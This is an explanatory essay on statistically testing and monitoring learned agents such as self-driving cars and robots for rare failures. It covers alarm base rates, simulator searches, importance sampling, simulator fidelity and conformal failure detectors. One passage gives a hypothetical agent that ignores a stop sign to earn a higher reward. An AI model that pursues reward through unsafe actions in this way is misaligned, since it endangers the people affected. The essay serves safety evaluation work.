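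Betschinske and colleagues assess ten ways to reduce road testing, including simulated driving and the use of prior knowledge. They find substantial shortcomings in all of them and conclude that none can fully replace road tests.

### Why most alarms can be false

Rarity also affects how often a monitor's alarms are correct. Suppose one episode in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects 99 per cent of dangerous episodes but also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of safe ones. In a million episodes, 100 are dangerous, and the monitor detects 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms in the 999,900 safe episodes. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 per cent, are therefore correct.

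If d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of episodes that are dangerous, the chance that an alarm is right is

πd/(πd + (1 − π)f).

Raising the detection rate d from 99 to 100 per cent makes almost no difference to the share of alarms that are right. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate f would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent. A designer could instead require a second monitor to confirm each alarm. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent, 49 per cent of the confirmed alarms would be right, but the pair would miss about twice as many dangers as one monitor. However, two monitors that use the same sensor are likely to make the same mistakes.

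Test results can hide this problem because developers often test on data with many failures. Collisions occurred in 59 of SMARLA's 1,000 highway episodes, and 40 of its 86 alarms were right. If the error rates stayed the same but only one episode in 10,000 ended in a collision, about one alarm in 720 would be right.

The detection rate is itself hard to measure. By the rule of three, engineers need about 300 dangerous episodes without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor misses at most 1 per cent of dangers. If one episode in 10,000 is dangerous, they would have to record about 3 million episodes to find that many.

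Rare dangers also make training difficult. If one episode in 10,000 is dangerous, a predictor that always answers "safe" is right 99.99 per cent of the time, so training to maximise accuracy may produce exactly that predictor. Developers can instead train on equal numbers of safe and dangerous episodes, but the predictor's probabilities then apply to that artificial mixture. A predicted 90 per cent chance of danger means odds of 9 to 1 in the training data. In operation, safe episodes outnumber dangerous ones by 9,999 to 1, so the real odds are 9 to 9,999, a chance of about 0.09 per cent. The score can still rank episodes by danger, but developers have to choose the alarm threshold using the real frequency of dangerous episodes.

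### Searching a simulator for failures

If dangerous episodes are too rare in the real world, engineers can look for them in a simulator. Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, pairs SMARLA with STARLA, a search method for use before deployment. STARLA looks for "functional faults", in which the agent reaches an unsafe state, as opposed to "reward faults", in which it only performs badly. An agent can behave unsafely and still earn a higher reward, for example by ignoring a stop sign to arrive sooner.

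STARLA starts with a population of episodes and, like SMARLA, groups similar states and trains a random forest to recognise faulty episodes. An evolutionary algorithm then favours promising episodes and combines parts of them into new candidates, which STARLA reruns to check that the fault occurs. This concentrates a limited number of simulations on likely faults. Zolfagharian compared STARLA with random testing on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley.

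Adaptive stress testing looks for likely failures. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A second learning agent controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as sensor noise or the movements of other aircraft, and earns a reward for causing a failure. The reward also includes the sum of the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities, so unlikely disturbances reduce the reward more.

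Suppose a car crashes if a pedestrian stops suddenly and a sensor reading arrives late, and each event has a probability of 0.01. It also crashes if three sensors fail together, and each failure has a probability of 0.001. If the events are independent, the two combinations have probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in a billion, with natural logarithms of −9.2 and −20.7. The search therefore ranks the pedestrian and late reading above the triple sensor failure. This gives engineers a plausible failure to fix, but not the total crash rate, because thousands of less likely failures could add up to a larger risk.

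Records of human crashes are another source of rare situations. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These tests leave out situations that human drivers handle safely but the software might not.

Finding more faults does not necessarily make an agent much safer. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) cite an old study of IBM software in which more than 60 per cent of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of these could help less than fixing one common fault.

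One model compares tests that sample ordinary driving with tests divided equally among selected types of scenario. Suppose an agent has one fault, which causes a failure in one of every 10,000 ordinary scenarios, and engineers can run 1,000 tests. If the tests sample ordinary driving, there is a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault. If engineers instead divide the tests among ten types of scenario, each type gets 100 tests. When the fault occurs only in a type that makes up 1 per cent of driving, it causes a failure in one of every 100 scenarios of that type, and the chance of missing it falls to 37 per cent. But when that type makes up half of all driving, the chance of missing the fault is 98 per cent, worse than with ordinary driving. Targeted tests are therefore most useful for faults in uncommon situations, provided that the selected types include those situations.

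### From staged failures to a failure rate

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the simulator, then corrects the estimate for this change. Each simulated drive x gets a weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the drive's probability in the real world and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulator. The estimated crash rate over N drives is the sum of the weights of the drives that crashed, divided by N.

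Suppose the car ahead brakes hard on one drive in 1,000, and the agent crashes on 2 per cent of those drives and on no others. Its true crash rate is 2 in 100,000. Ten thousand ordinary drives would probably contain no crash. If the engineers make the car ahead brake hard on half of the simulated drives, about 100 of the 10,000 will end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/10,000, which is 2 in 100,000. An ordinary simulation would need about 5 million drives to produce 100 crashes and similar precision.

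This saving depends on knowing where the crashes happen. The 5,000 simulated drives without hard braking each have a weight of 1.998, so a single crash among them would raise the estimate from 2 to 22 in 100,000. Even if none of them crashes, the rule of three excludes only crash rates above 60 in 100,000 for such drives. The estimate of 2 in 100,000 is therefore reliable only if the agent has no important weakness besides hard braking.

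In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published a much more ambitious version in *Nature*. They trained the simulated vehicles around a car to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, and kept the weights needed to recover the natural crash rate. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggled with this task because most driving is uneventful. Their "dense reinforcement learning" removed the uneventful states from the training data and connected the critical ones. They tested a real automated car on test tracks with simulated traffic, and reported that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

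Liu and Feng called the wider problem the "curse of rarity" in a 2024 article. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites that article and an earlier driving test that mixed natural and adversarial traffic. Faster testing reduces the random error in the simulated crash rate but does not correct errors in the simulator.

The assumed frequency of each situation can also be wrong. If the car ahead actually brakes hard on one drive in 200, the correct weight is 0.01 and the crash rate is 10 in 100,000, five times the estimate. Zhao and colleagues account for frequency by multiplying the failure rate for each type of scenario by how often that type occurs, then adding the results to get an overall failure rate. They note that the frequencies change over time, for instance when roadworks begin.

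### Risk Estimation Fidelity

Zhao and colleagues propose a direct test of whether a simulator gives the right failure rate. A simulator achieves Risk Estimation Fidelity if, with probability at least 1 − α, its estimate of the failure rate is within a tolerance ε of the real-world estimate. The estimates can differ because both samples are limited or because the simulator is biased. More runs reduce the sampling error but not the bias, which requires a better simulator.

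In one illustration, 500 road scenarios contain 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4 per cent. The simulator produces 45 near misses in 2,000 comparable scenarios, or 2.25 per cent. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the probability that the difference is within tolerance is 83 per cent, short of the required 95. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises this to 91 per cent. In a further hypothetical case, engineers improve the simulator, which then produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, or 2.9 per cent, and passes.

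The engineers can now run 50,000 simulated scenarios, which give a rate between 2.69 and 2.98 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Adding the tolerance on both sides widens the range to between 0.7 and 5.0 per cent, and the confidence for the real rate is only 90 per cent because either step could be wrong. By the same approximations, the original 500 road scenarios alone give a narrower range at that confidence, from 2.1 to 4.7 per cent.

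More simulated runs would not solve this, because the tolerance has to cover the random error in the road estimate as well as any bias. Zhao and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller tolerance, but that would take more road data. The simulator could be more useful for evaluating a later version of the agent that has not driven on the road, but the engineers would have to check that the simulator's accuracy carries over to the new version.

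A tolerance of 2 percentage points is useless for rare crashes. If the true crash rate were one in a million, a simulator that never produced a crash would still be well within that tolerance. A useful tolerance would require millions of road scenarios. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that their normal approximation fails for very rare events. Near misses are easier to count, but reducing them may not reduce crashes by the same proportion.

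Even an exact match between the two rates would not show that the simulator produces the right failures. In the small-car tests, errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled out in the totals. Zhao and colleagues also note that their measure weights both kinds of error equally, although a missed hazard is much worse than a simulated failure that never happens on the road.

### Detectors calibrated on successes alone

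Another way to cope with a lack of failure data is to learn what success looks like and raise an alarm when a run looks different. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a detector, FAIL-Detect, for robots that learn by imitating people. It trains a model to score how unusual each moment is compared with successful demonstrations, then sets the alarm threshold using scores from separate successful runs by the robot.

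The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which bounds the false-alarm rate without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve or any other shape. In the simplest version, the designer records the highest score from each of 19 successful runs and uses the largest of these as the threshold. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20. It has a one in 20 chance of being the largest, so the chance of a false alarm at any point in the run is at most 5 per cent.

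FAIL-Detect uses a threshold that changes during the task, because reaching for an object and lifting it may normally produce different scores. The most consistent score came from a neural network that learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into values that follow a bell curve. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce values far from the centre of the curve, which give a high score.

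Xu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They moved the simulated camera up 10 centimetres partway through a run. On the real robot, they pulled the towel during folding, crumpled it beforehand and added a spatula, or used a towel of an unfamiliar colour.

The evaluation used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm. Choosing the best score in each setting gave an average of about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robot. These averages somewhat overstate the method's performance, because a designer has to choose a score before seeing the results. A detector with 76 per cent balanced accuracy and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would detect only 57 per cent of failures.

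The detector was fast enough to use during a task. Computing its leading score took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, an earlier method that generates 256 possible action sequences each time. In nearly all the simulated settings, STAC raised its alarm only after a successful run would normally have finished.

The monitors did worse when the real robot started with a crumpled or unfamiliar towel. Thresholds set from ordinary runs often marked most of these attempts as failures, including successful ones. The false-alarm guarantee no longer applied because the new runs did not resemble those used to set the threshold. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the successes were slow or jerky enough to deserve an alarm. Thresholds set from successful runs in the changed conditions worked better, but a designer cannot collect such runs for an unforeseen change.

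A limit on false alarms does not limit missed alarms. Suppose a detector gives each run a random score. Conformal prediction would still set a valid threshold, and the detector would raise an alarm in about 5 per cent of runs, whether they succeeded or failed. It would therefore miss about 95 per cent of failures. This problem would not show up in calibration, which uses only scores from successful runs.

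Bounding how often a detector misses failures requires data from failures, or an assumption about how the detector's scores for failures differ from its scores for successes. Podolinsky and colleagues used failed runs, but their bound applies only to failures like the ones they collected. If a robot dropped an object in every recorded failure, those runs provide no evidence about whether the detector would notice the robot crushing one.

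### Dangers that nobody has listed

ISO 21448 separates unknown hazardous scenarios from known ones. Betschinske and colleagues list exploration of real-world scenarios and long-term fleet testing among the standard's recommended methods. Both methods are slow. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would drive about 22 million miles a year, so it would take an average of 4.6 years to encounter a situation that occurs once in 100 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would encounter it after about 25 weeks, but by then many cars would be using the same software.

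Engineers can use a statistical method called Good–Turing estimation to judge how likely the next unusual event is to be of a new type. If a fleet has recorded 500 unusual events, and 30 types of event have occurred exactly once, the chance is about 30/500, or 6 per cent. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide events into types, and it does not show whether the new event will be dangerous. It also accounts only for events that a person or detector noticed.

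Kalra and Paddock expect uncertainty to remain even with better testing methods. They propose pilot studies before widespread use, and regulations designed to change as evidence arrives. Zhao and colleagues accept that testing alone cannot demonstrate extremely high reliability, and suggest using Bayesian statistics to combine test results with prior knowledge. It is still difficult to turn that knowledge into justified probabilities, particularly for a new kind of agent.

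A monitor can sometimes work without estimates of how likely each danger is. A braking rule works the same way whether an obstacle appears every day or once in a century, so engineers do not have to list every obstacle in advance. They still have to find the dangers that the sensors would miss or the brakes could not handle.
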